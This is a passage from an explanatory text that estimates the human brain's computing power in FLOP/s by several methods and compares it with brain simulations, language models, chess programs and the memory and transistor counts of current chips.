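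Other signals probably add less. Neurons release peptides, larger molecules that drift between cells and affect whole groups of them, but a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release a single packet. Glia take part in some signalling, but one estimate is that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Direct electrical junctions are harder to dismiss because they work continuously. If a program has to update them every millisecond, they would take about as much computation as ordinary synapses even if they were a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, which is weaker evidence than a count would be.

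His total for the mechanistic method remains 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, because adding two or three items of similar size makes little difference to a range that covers four powers of ten.

### The Landauer limit

The limit method needs no model of the neuron. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature *T*:

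least energy per bit = *k* × *T* × ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, about 310 degrees above absolute zero, this is

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, published a similar bound of 1.6 × 10²² in 2016. His figure is higher because he took the minimum energy at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, less than half of what the formula gives.

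Converting bits to FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits each operation erases. If each erases only one bit, the limit is 6.7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. An operation that overwrites two 8-bit numbers erases up to 16 bits, which lowers the limit to about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With 64-bit numbers, the limit falls to about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that doing the brain's tasks takes more operations per second than the limits from Landauer's principle allow, but he doesn't regard the argument as conclusive. The principle applies only to operations that erase information, and a machine could in theory compute without erasing any. The principle also limits only what the brain itself does, and a computer might need many operations to reproduce something that a cell does through chemistry with very little energy.

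The brain probably operates far below the limit. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy. Dividing 6.7 × 10²¹ by those factors gives about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, which is within Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The agreement is only suggestive because bits and FLOP are different units, but this estimate doesn't depend on a count of synapses.

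### Traffic between neurons

Supercomputers also have a measure for communication. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, is the rate at which a machine can follow links through a large network. AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI, applied it to the brain by treating each synapse as a link. As Carlsmith reports, it estimated that the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In the few computers that AI Impacts compared, every 10¹² FLOP/s came with about 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS, or one link for every 590 FLOP. If the brain had the same balance, its computing power would be

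(0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴) × 590 ≈ 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

AI Impacts itself gives the upper end as 3 × 10¹⁷.

This method is closer to synapse counting than Carlsmith's separate treatment of it suggests. Multiplying AI Impacts' estimate of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses by its firing rate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second gives exactly its range for TEPS. The method differs only in using 590 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100, and the 590 reflects how engineers build supercomputers. Arithmetic on a chip takes less time and energy than communication, so supercomputers do a lot of arithmetic for each link. The brain has far more connections per part, and there is little reason to expect it to have the same ratio of arithmetic to communication. The estimate is therefore probably too high. Carlsmith did not vet it, and says he included it mostly to encourage further work.

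### A recent estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸

Estimates above Carlsmith's range still appear. Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, a preprint, reach 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In their model, small groups of neurons store information in the exact timing of spike patterns that repeat. They calculate that a brain built this way could hold about 7.5 × 10¹⁸ bytes, thousands of times more than most estimates. They then assume that the brain goes through all of that memory every 50 milliseconds, and that each operation on 64-bit numbers reads two of them and writes one:

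(7.5 × 10¹⁸ × 8 bits) / (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 seconds) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

Both assumptions are hard to accept. A brain that used its whole memory 20 times a second would have most of its neurons constantly active, which would take more energy than the brain has available. The storage figure also depends on neurons telling spike times apart to within 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, the Planck time, which Ma and Guo take as the physical limit. At that resolution, the timing of one spike within a 20-millisecond window carries 138 bits. At a resolution of one millisecond, which is closer to neurons' usual precision, it carries about 4 bits.

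Their second method gives 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It counts synapses in the usual way, with 1,000 to 10,000 operations per spike for each of 86 billion neurons, but assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the same calculation gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's count with one FLOP per spike.

Ma and Guo defend the higher figure with Landauer's principle. By their calculation, 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations on 64-bit numbers need at least 2.37 watts, and the brain spends about 3 watts on computing and communication. They conclude that the brain is 79% efficient and that their estimate is reasonable. The calculation shows only that the estimate is physically possible, as any smaller number would be. The estimate also implies that neurons are almost perfectly efficient, but Laughlin and colleagues found that they use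 at least 100,000 times the minimum energy.

### How the figure rises with biological detail

The very highest estimates answer a different question. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked what it would take to simulate a human brain in real time at various levels of detail. The basic calculation at each level is

FLOP/s = number of items × FLOP per item at each step × steps per second

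A more detailed simulation has more items to track. It usually also needs shorter steps, because small things change faster. The result climbs very quickly:

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Activity of populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ |
| Voltages and currents throughout each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of chemicals in each part of the cell | 10²⁵ |
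| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These figures are rough even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that the second row's inputs don't give the stated answer. Multiplying 10¹⁵ items by 10 FLOP each and 1,000 steps per second gives 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The highest estimates are even less certain. Henry Markram, who led some of the largest brain-simulation projects, put a real-time molecular simulation at about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s. The table's last row is more than ten trillion times higher, although it also describes molecules.

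Sandberg and Bostrom held a workshop on simulating whole brains and informally polled participants on how much detail a simulation would need. Most chose a level somewhere between individual spikes and chemical concentrations. Grace gives the three most favoured levels as 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists, and they were considering emulation, which means copying a brain closely enough that the copy behaves as the original would. Emulation may take more detail than doing the same tasks equally well, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not claim that a computer needs molecular detail to think.

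### Enough to do the job, or enough to simulate the biology

The spread between all these estimates comes from a handful of assumptions, and they don't contribute equally:

| Assumption | Range in the estimates | Effect on the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10 times |
| Average firing rate | 0.1 to 1 spikes per second | 10 times |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 to 590 | about 600 times |
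| When to update a synapse | at each spike, or every millisecond | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| Detail inside the cell | a simple rule, or single molecules | up to 10³⁰ times |

Better measurements could settle the first two rows of the table, but those rows account for a factor of only about 100. The level of detail matters far more than everything else in the table, and it depends on what the computer is for.

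A program that tracked the current through every transistor in a pocket calculator would need a vast number of operations for each sum, while one that only had to give the same answers would need a handful. Both programs match the calculator in some sense, and neither figure is the single correct measure of its computing power. Similarly, simulating the chemistry of the brain's cells might take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, while 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might be enough to do what those cells achieve together.

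Moravec's estimate works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he said is probably too little to simulate a real neuron. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of about a thousand neurons at a time without modelling any of them individually. He also considered the reverse case, in which a person carries out a computer's instructions by hand. A person manages less than one instruction per second, so by that measure the brain is at least 10¹⁴ times slower than the computer he thought could replace it.

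Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a new bridge needs by looking at an old one. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, that many is enough, though a better design might need fewer. If the old bridge is made of steel, it makes little sense to ask how many bricks it is "equivalent" to. He therefore asks only how many FLOP/s would be enough to do the brain's tasks, and avoids calling any number equivalent to the brain. None of his methods finds the minimum, since a program could do some of these tasks with less computation than the brain uses.

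Researchers cannot easily tell from the brain itself which details a computer could leave out. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulated 6502, a simple processor from the 1970s. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the methods did not reveal how it processes information. More complete recordings of the brain may not show which details can be left out either, unless researchers also learn what each circuit is for.

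Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. These probabilities are subjective, and he admits that his choice of experts may have favoured low numbers. Even so, 10¹⁵ seems a sensible middle estimate. The calculations that put the requirement above 10¹⁸ mostly include more biological detail than the task seems to need, or assume firing rates that the brain cannot sustain. The case against a figure well below 10¹⁵ is weaker, since the simplest synapse count and a corrected version of Moravec's scaling both allow 10¹³ or less.

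All of these figures assume that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

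## Why equal operation counts do not mean equal performance

In 2026 a supercomputer in Shenzhen ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain, at about 24 times the middle estimate for the brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The model's design gave it no way to recognise a face or follow a sentence. Language models write competent essays using about a hundredth of that estimate.

### Models with as many neurons as a brain

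Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe the Shenzhen run. Their program simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes, which are separate computers joined by a fast network. It sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Each node can do at most 120.6 × 10¹² operations per second on 64-bit numbers, so

utilisation = 24.44 × 10¹⁵ / (18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1%

The neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, lets the total leak away over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold. Brain scans determined how many neurons each region got and how likely any two regions were to connect. Nobody has mapped the individual synapses in a human brain, so the program draws their strengths and delays at random. The strengths then stay fixed, because Feng and colleagues left out learning. Biologists don't know enough about it to set the rules for a whole brain.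 Feng and colleagues tested how well the program scaled up, and they plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons in a normal and an epileptic state, but they didn't give the model any task.

The random synapses matter more than the low utilisation. To save memory, CerebroSim can discard a synapse and regenerate it from a random seed whenever a spike has to pass through it. In Kolmogorov's terms, a short program and a map of the regions are enough to describe all 100 trillion synapses, which is possible only because they hold nothing the model has learned. An untrained language model also has random parameters, and it writes gibberish while doing exactly as many operations per token as it will after training.

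An earlier model, described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022), did attempt a task. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to compute when the neurons fired at about 7 Hz on average, and 119 seconds at 30 Hz. The team based the model on scans of one member, who also rated how pleasant he found 30 pictures while in a scanner.

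Lu and colleagues adjusted the currents flowing into the simulation's visual cortex until its activity matched scans of a man viewing pictures, then let the signals spread through the rest of the model. A separate statistical formula, fitted to the man's real brain activity, turned the simulated activity into ratings, which had a correlation of 0.575 with the ratings he gave. The simulation never processed the pictures itself. Since the information about each picture came from the man's visual cortex, the experiment tested how well the model passes signals between regions, and it is weak evidence that the model can judge a picture.

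A Japanese and American team chose more detail and a smaller brain. They simulated a mouse's cortex, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. GeekWire reports that the model divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments and needs up to 32 seconds for one second of activity. Feng and colleagues cite a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is under 2% of what Fugaku can do. Running the same model in real time would take

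32 × 7 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

or about 200 times the middle estimate for a whole human brain. The simulated cortex was in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we study the brain* (2025). It cannot learn, and it has no detailed input from the senses. Anton Arkhipov, one of the team's leaders, told GeekWire that the work concerns technical feasibility, and that biologically realistic simulations would need far more experimental data.

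Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, ran a model of the visual areas of a macaque monkey's cortex with nearly as many synapses as the mouse model:

| | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slower than real time | Detail of each neuron |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not reported | single point |
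| Lu and colleagues | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times | single point |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 times | hundreds of compartments |
| Golosio and colleagues | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | 32 graphics processors | 15 times | single point |

The macaque model ran about twice as fast, relative to real time, on 32 graphics processors as the mouse model did on more than 145,000 nodes. Most of the difference comes from how much detail the models simulate inside each neuron, and neither model can do anything that a monkey or a mouse does.

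Neuron counts are also a poor guide to ability among living brains. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but nearly all of them are in its cerebellum.

### What slows the simulations down

A utilisation of 1% sounds like bad programming, but it is close to what the hardware allows. When a neuron fires, the program looks up its thousands of synapses, finds their targets scattered across memory, and does very little arithmetic for each. A node of the Shenzhen machine reads about 8 × 10¹² bytes per second from its fastest memory, so it has to do about 15 operations per byte to reach its peak. Suppose that each synapse takes up 8 bytes and needs one addition. The program could then reach at most

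1 / (8 × 15) ≈ 0.8% of peak

The real program also updates the neurons, which takes more arithmetic per byte, and it loses time waiting for the network, so the close match with 1.1% is partly luck.

The network is a problem because the messages are small. *A Low-latency Communication Design for Brain Simulations* (2022) puts the total traffic for a human brain at over 10¹² bits per second, with each message arriving within milliseconds. The network links of one node in Shenzhen can carry 1.6 × 10¹² bits per second, so the total is manageable. But CerebroSim runs 16 processes on each node, and each process sends its neurons' spikes to about 19,000 others on average, in messages of 357 bytes. The links reach full speed only with packets of several thousand bytes. Messages of 357 bytes would use about 4% of a link's capacity if they were sent separately.

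Feng and colleagues got around much of this by bundling messages that travel in the same direction. They also used the time a real spike takes to travel along an axon. If a spike isn't due for another 20 steps, the program can send it early, while the processors are busy with something else. With these changes, the whole program ran 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard communication software. Golosio and colleagues still describe spike traffic between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons.

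Newer hardware helps less than its FLOP/s suggest. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak operations per second have grown about 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over 20 years, those rates compound to about 59,000-fold for operations, 110-fold for memory bandwidth and 29-fold for bandwidth between chips. Lu and colleagues limited their simulated neurons to an average of 1,000 synapses or fewer because memory access and communication could not keep up with more.

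Better networks would make the simulations faster, but the synapses would still be random. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the lack of data as a more fundamental limit than the hardware. Researchers rarely have data on both the wiring and the activity of the same animal's brain, and many different settings of a model often fit recordings of activity alone equally well.

### A language model on 10¹³ operations per second

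To produce a token, a language model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes 2 FLOP per active parameter. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 49 billion active parameters. At an assumed 100 tokens per second it needs

2 × 49 × 10⁹ × 100 ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

This is 1% of the middle estimate for the brain and about 1/2,500 of the rate CerebroSim sustained. The figure leaves out the work of comparing each token with the text before it, which grows with the length of the conversation. But 100 tokens per second is much faster than people write. At the expert typist's pace of about 2.7 tokens per second, the model would need less than 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

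Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. A chain of 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ operations, which is one second of a brain's work on the middle estimate. The expert typist would need about an hour just to type it.

Models of roughly this size can translate, summarise, answer exam questions and write short programs about as well as many trained people. They are much less reliable on projects that take weeks. They keep nothing from a conversation after it ends unless other software saves notes for them, and they have no body to control. It is hard to say more exactly which abilities 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for, because many of the best test results come from models whose developers don't publish their size. Outsiders can't work out, for instance, how many operations OpenAI's agents use to complete a research task.

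The figure of 10¹⁵ also covers sight, balance, movement and everything else a brain does, so comparing a language model with it is somewhat misleading. If language and deliberate reasoning account for a tenth of the brain's operations, the gap shrinks from a hundredfold to tenfold, which is well within the uncertainty of the estimate. Language models show that a machine can have many of the abilities people associate with intelligence while doing far fewer than 10¹⁵ operations, but they don't refute that figure for a whole brain.

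### Deep Blue and a phone

Chess once seemed to support the idea that equal computing power gives equal performance. Deep Blue narrowly beat Kasparov with about a thirtieth of a brain's computing power. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) took this as support for his estimate of the brain's power, because he thought Kasparov's brain might bring only about that much effective power to chess. He credited 40 years of progress in computer chess to a few good ideas and especially to a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore.

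The figure of one thirtieth applies only to chess. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS came from chips built to process chess moves, and its general-purpose processors provided about 1,000 MIPS. For any other task, the machine had about 1/100,000 of the power that Moravec attributed to a brain.

The figure did not hold up even for chess. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level result. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions per second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue. If the phone managed around 500 MIPS, it had 1/200,000 of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain. By the same reasoning, grandmasters would have to be thousands of times less efficient at chess than Kasparov was in 1997. It is much more likely that the programs had improved, and that the earlier match between computing power and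 chess strength depended on how inefficient chess programs were at the time.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers call this kind of improvement algorithmic efficiency, and they usually measure it by how much less computation is needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the gain at 2 to 6 times a year. Over five years, the lower rate would cut the computation needed by a factor of 32, and the higher rate by a factor of almost 7,800.

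The disagreement may be partly because the gain has no single value. An earlier estimate found that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient in a decade, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) can account for a gain of only about 3,360 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7, and improvements that help equally at every scale contributed 2.6. The remaining factor of about 350 came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, the design behind current language models. An LSTM has to process a text one word at a time, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once.

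The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. With only 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny amount by current standards, better algorithms might bring just a 20-fold gain over ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law (a doubling of hardware efficiency every two years). Estimates of algorithmic progress can therefore differ more than a hundredfold, depending on the amount of computation assumed.

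Another method compares finished models instead of running experiments. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less training computation than any model before them. This comparison includes everything developers did to improve a model, but few models qualify. Existing estimates of the yearly efficiency gain still differ by a factor of ten, according to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

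Tadepalli also separates efficiency, the amount of work an AI system does per unit of computation, from capability, the range of tasks it can do at all. Simple models of research treat the two as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible. The same objection applies to adding up operations across machines. A thousand copies of a weak model do a thousand times as many operations as one copy, but if one copy can't understand a proof, a thousand probably can't either. Tadepalli's model assumes this, but he did not measure it, and copies that check each other's work can sometimes do better than one.

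### Training, data and number formats

The figure of 10¹³ FLOP/s is for running a model that somebody has already trained. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, because the program also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with 49 billion active parameters and 10¹³ tokens of text, the total is

6 × 49 × 10⁹ × 10¹³ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same model would have to run at 100 tokens per second for about 9,500 years to use that much. A brain has no separate training phase, since it learns while it works. A computer with the brain's operations per second would therefore have enough power to run a suitable program but might be far too slow to train one.

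People also learn language with 10,000 to 100,000 times less text than a model trained on 10¹³ tokens. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly what a child might hear. These models do fairly well on tests of grammar but have learned far less about the world than models trained on the usual amount of text.

Text is only part of what a person takes in. At about 17 bits per token, the model's 10¹³ tokens come to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. If the retina sends an estimated 10⁷ bits per second, a person's eyes deliver about 35 times as much in 30 years. But children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently, so visual data can't be the main reason that people need so few words. The genome may give people a head start. Children can also choose what to look at, ask questions and try things out, whereas a model in its main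 phase of training gets whatever text comes next.

Language models can learn quickly in one sense. Given three examples of an invented word game, a model can often play a fourth round correctly. But its parameters don't change, so what it learned is gone by the next conversation, whereas a person might remember the game for years.

The format of the numbers makes operation counts even harder to compare. A B200 package does about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers but only about 4 × 10¹³ on 64-bit numbers, less than a hundredth as many. Language models work well with 8-bit numbers. A simulation of each neuron's voltage needs more accuracy, because small errors build up. Lu and colleagues found that computing in steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.001 milliseconds changed the voltages by around 5% over one simulated second, and by more over longer periods. Using the shorter steps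 would take about a thousand times as many operations.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning. On this view, the brain uses its neurons less efficiently for abstract reasoning than for sight and movement.

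The brain may be far more efficient at some tasks than at others. By Moravec's figures, the whole brain does at least 10¹⁴ times as much computation as a person working through instructions by hand. If he is right, no single operation count can predict performance across tasks. Computers should overtake people first at the tasks brains do least efficiently, which fits the early success of computers in arithmetic and chess.

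The paradox has largely disappeared for perception. Programs now label photographs and transcribe clear speech about as well as people, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities. Machine perception still fails on odd cases, such as the scanned bills that one of the office agents could not handle. Robots' hands have improved less, and robots still generally take longer than a person to fold a shirt.

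A lack of data may be a simpler explanation for the part that remains. People have published trillions of words, but nobody has recorded nearly as much data on what hands feel and do. If this is the cause, robots should improve as companies record more of their movements, even on the same processors, but they may also need much more computing power if the cause is evolution's long head start. It is too early to tell whether one or both explanations are right.

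The paradox may also look stronger than it is because people remember the surprising cases and overlook tasks that are easy for both people and computers, such as sorting a short list, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. Nobody has established how often tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines across a fair sample of tasks.

### Whether a count can still mark what is feasible

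Moravec defends operation counts by arguing that programs can't work until the hardware is fast enough, however good their ideas are. He notes that the computers used in AI research stayed at around 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computing became far cheaper, but spending per machine fell just as fast, from $10 million in the mid-1960s to $10,000 for a workstation in the late 1980s. By 1997 ordinary machines had passed 100 MIPS, and programs were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

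The research on algorithmic progress gives this argument some modern support, because it suggests that some good algorithms can't be recognised until hardware is fast enough to test them. The transformer's advantage is small in small training runs, and even a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP would have taken one of Moravec's 100 MIPS computers two or three years. A researcher who had thought of the transformer in 1997 might have tried it, seen little benefit and dropped it.

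The defence is weaker if the threshold is the brain's own operations per second. In 2008 Roadrunner, an American supercomputer, became the first to sustain 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the standard benchmark. By the middle estimate, it was fast enough to do what a brain does. But no program that ran on it had anything like a person's range of abilities, and language models that could hold a useful conversation were more than ten years away.

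Training explains the delay better. Roadrunner was fast enough to run a current language model, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s it would have taken about 93 years to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training calculated above. A data centre with 100,000 B200s, running at 30% of its peak 8-bit speed, could finish the same training in about six hours.

An operation count can therefore show roughly when a known method becomes affordable, as long as it includes training as well as running. It works poorly as a lower limit for all methods, as shown by the phone that played grandmaster chess. It is also much easier to apply in hindsight. To use it on language models in 2008, a forecaster would have needed to know how many operations it takes to train a transformer, nine years before anyone published the design.

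## When a single chip could match the brain

Depending on the measure, a single chip either overtook the human brain several years ago or is still decades from doing so, if it ever does. The date also depends on how much silicon counts as one chip.

Three current processors cover the usual meanings of "one chip". *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026* (Martin, 2026) includes all three. Nvidia's Rubin is a package of two large dies. Nvidia says it has 336 billion transistors, which is about 168 billion per die if the split is even. AMD's MI455X is a package with 320 billion transistors. According to Tom's Hardware, it has eight compute dies stacked on two larger ones, with two more for communication. Cerebras's newest wafer-scale chip, the WSE-3 Turbo, has 4 trillion transistors, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026).

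### Four thresholds

The easiest threshold for a chip to reach is 86 billion transistors, one for each neuron in the brain. The next is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle estimate for the brain. The third is 100 terabytes of memory, enough for 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each. The hardest is a circuit for each of those synapses, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ transistors by a calculation explained below.

| | One Rubin die | Rubin package | MI455X package | WSE-3 Turbo |
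| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors, against 86 billion neurons | passes, 2 times | passes, 3.9 times | passes, 3.7 times | passes, 47 times |
| 16-bit FLOP/s, against 10¹⁵ | passes, 2 times | passes, 4 times | passes, 5 times | passes, up to 250 times |
| Memory, against 100 terabytes | well under 1 gigabyte | 288 gigabytes, 350 times too little | 432 gigabytes, 230 times too little | 44 gigabytes, 2,300 times too little |
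| Transistors, against a circuit per synapse | 12,500 times too few | 6,300 times too few | 6,600 times too few | 530 times too few |

Wafer-scale chips passed the first threshold in 2019. Packages passed it in 2022, when Apple joined two dies with a total of 114 billion transistors, and single dies passed it in 2023 with Apple's M3 Max, which has 92 billion. This threshold is the least informative, because a transistor does much less than a neuron.

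Single dies reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2022, when Nvidia's H100 ran at almost exactly that speed on 16-bit numbers. The table's figure for Cerebras assumes that most of the numbers are zeros, which the processor can skip, but even a tenth of that figure would be far above the threshold.

The result depends on the number format. On 32-bit numbers, Nvidia lists 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a Rubin package, about an eighth of what it needs to match the brain, and AMD lists 3.15 × 10¹⁴ for the MI455X. On 64-bit numbers, Rubin reaches only 3.3 × 10¹³, slightly less than the earlier B200, and the MI455X only 5 × 10¹². Manufacturers have been giving up 64-bit arithmetic to make room for the short formats that AI models use, so these packages give no basis for predicting when a chip could match the brain if that takes 64-bit precision. However, eight bits are probably enough for adding up signals at synapses,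 and Rubin does 1.75 × 10¹⁶ operations per second on 8-bit numbers.

None of the processors has nearly enough memory. Even a full rack of 72 Rubin packages has only 20.7 terabytes of fast memory, plus up to 54 terabytes attached to its ordinary processors. Cerebras sells its wafers with separate memory units, but these are outside the chip. TeleInfoToday lists sizes of up to 1.2 petabytes (1,200 terabytes) for the 2024 version.

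A chip also has to read its memory fast enough. If each of 10¹⁴ synapses receives one spike per second, and the processor reads one byte each time, it has to read 100 terabytes per second. Nvidia gives 22 terabytes per second for Rubin on one page and 19.2 on another, so a package has about a fifth of the bandwidth it would need. The WSE-3 Turbo reads 43,000 terabytes per second, hundreds of times more than enough, because its memory sits among its cores, but that memory can hold less than a thousandth of the synapses. Some large flash drives now hold more than 100 terabytes, enough for every synapse, but at around 10 gigabytes per second, reading every synapse once would take nearly three hours.

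### Extrapolating to a circuit for every synapse

If a quantity keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

years = doubling time × log₂(target / present)

The target for the fourth threshold comes from TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip that IBM presented in 2014. *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface* (2014) gives it 5.4 billion transistors, a million neurons and 256 million synapses. That is 5.4 × 10⁹ / (2.56 × 10⁸) ≈ 21 transistors per synapse, so 10¹⁴ synapses need about 2.1 × 10¹⁵. Starting from a Rubin package,

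log₂(2.1 × 10¹⁵ / (3.36 × 10¹¹)) ≈ 12.6 doublings

which takes 25 years if transistor counts double every two years and 38 if they double every three. Using 10¹⁵ synapses instead adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 doublings.

| Starting point in 2026 | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One Rubin die | 2053 to 2067 | 2060 to 2077 |
| Rubin package | 2051 to 2064 | 2058 to 2074 |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 2044 to 2053 | 2051 to 2063 |

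Transistor counts have recently doubled roughly every two to three years. One Rubin die has 31 times as many transistors as TrueNorth had 12 years earlier, a doubling every 2.4 years. Counting the whole package, the doubling time is two years, but one of those doublings came from joining two dies. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that Rubin has 62% more transistors than Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200. Over two years, that is a slower rate, a doubling every 2.9 years. AMD's count grew faster, rising 72% over a predecessor from the year before, as ServeTheHome reports.

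Loihi 2, a newer chip that Intel introduced in 2021, also has about 21 transistors per synapse. Each chip has 2.3 billion transistors (Cutress, 2021, *Intel Rolls Out New Loihi 2 Neuromorphic Chip*). Intel built a system called Hala Point from 1,152 of them, with 128 billion synapses in total, or 111 million per chip.

But a synapse with 21 transistors can store very little. Loihi 2 has about 25 megabytes of memory, or 200 million bits, which is fewer than 2 bits per synapse even if the memory holds nothing else. At six transistors per bit, this memory takes up about 11 of the 21 transistors, and the other 10 are the synapse's share of the rest of the chip. With a full byte per synapse, as in the third threshold, the total would be 48 + 10 = 58 transistors. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that adds about 1.5 doublings, or three to four years, and moves the range for a Rubin package to between 2054 and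 2068.

One arithmetic circuit can serve many synapses in turn, because it can work a billion times per second while an average synapse receives at most about one spike per second. TrueNorth does this to some extent, since each of its cores updates its neurons one after another. Memory is harder to share. A machine with 10¹⁴ separate synaptic strengths has to store them all, which makes 100 terabytes the more useful threshold. Reaching it from the MI455X's 432 gigabytes takes 7.9 doublings, or 16 to 24 years at the same two rates, which gives 2042 to 2050.

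Wccftech reports that the memory dies in a Rubin package have another 2.5 trillion transistors. Including them would bring the dates for 10¹⁴ synapses forward to between 2045 and 2055. But these transistors only store bits for a processor to use, so they are not circuits for synapses in TrueNorth's sense.

### Neuromorphic chips and systems

Neuromorphic engineers have so far reached brain-like numbers by joining many chips. Their largest systems are still much further from the brain in synapses than in neurons:

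| | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrueNorth (one chip) | 1 million | 256 million | 256 | 0.063 watts |
| Loihi 2 (one chip, as used in Hala Point) | 1 million | 111 million | 111 | about 2 watts |
| Darwin III (one chip) | 2.35 million | over 100 million | about 43 | about 2 watts |
| Hala Point (1,152 chips) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | 2,600 watts at most |
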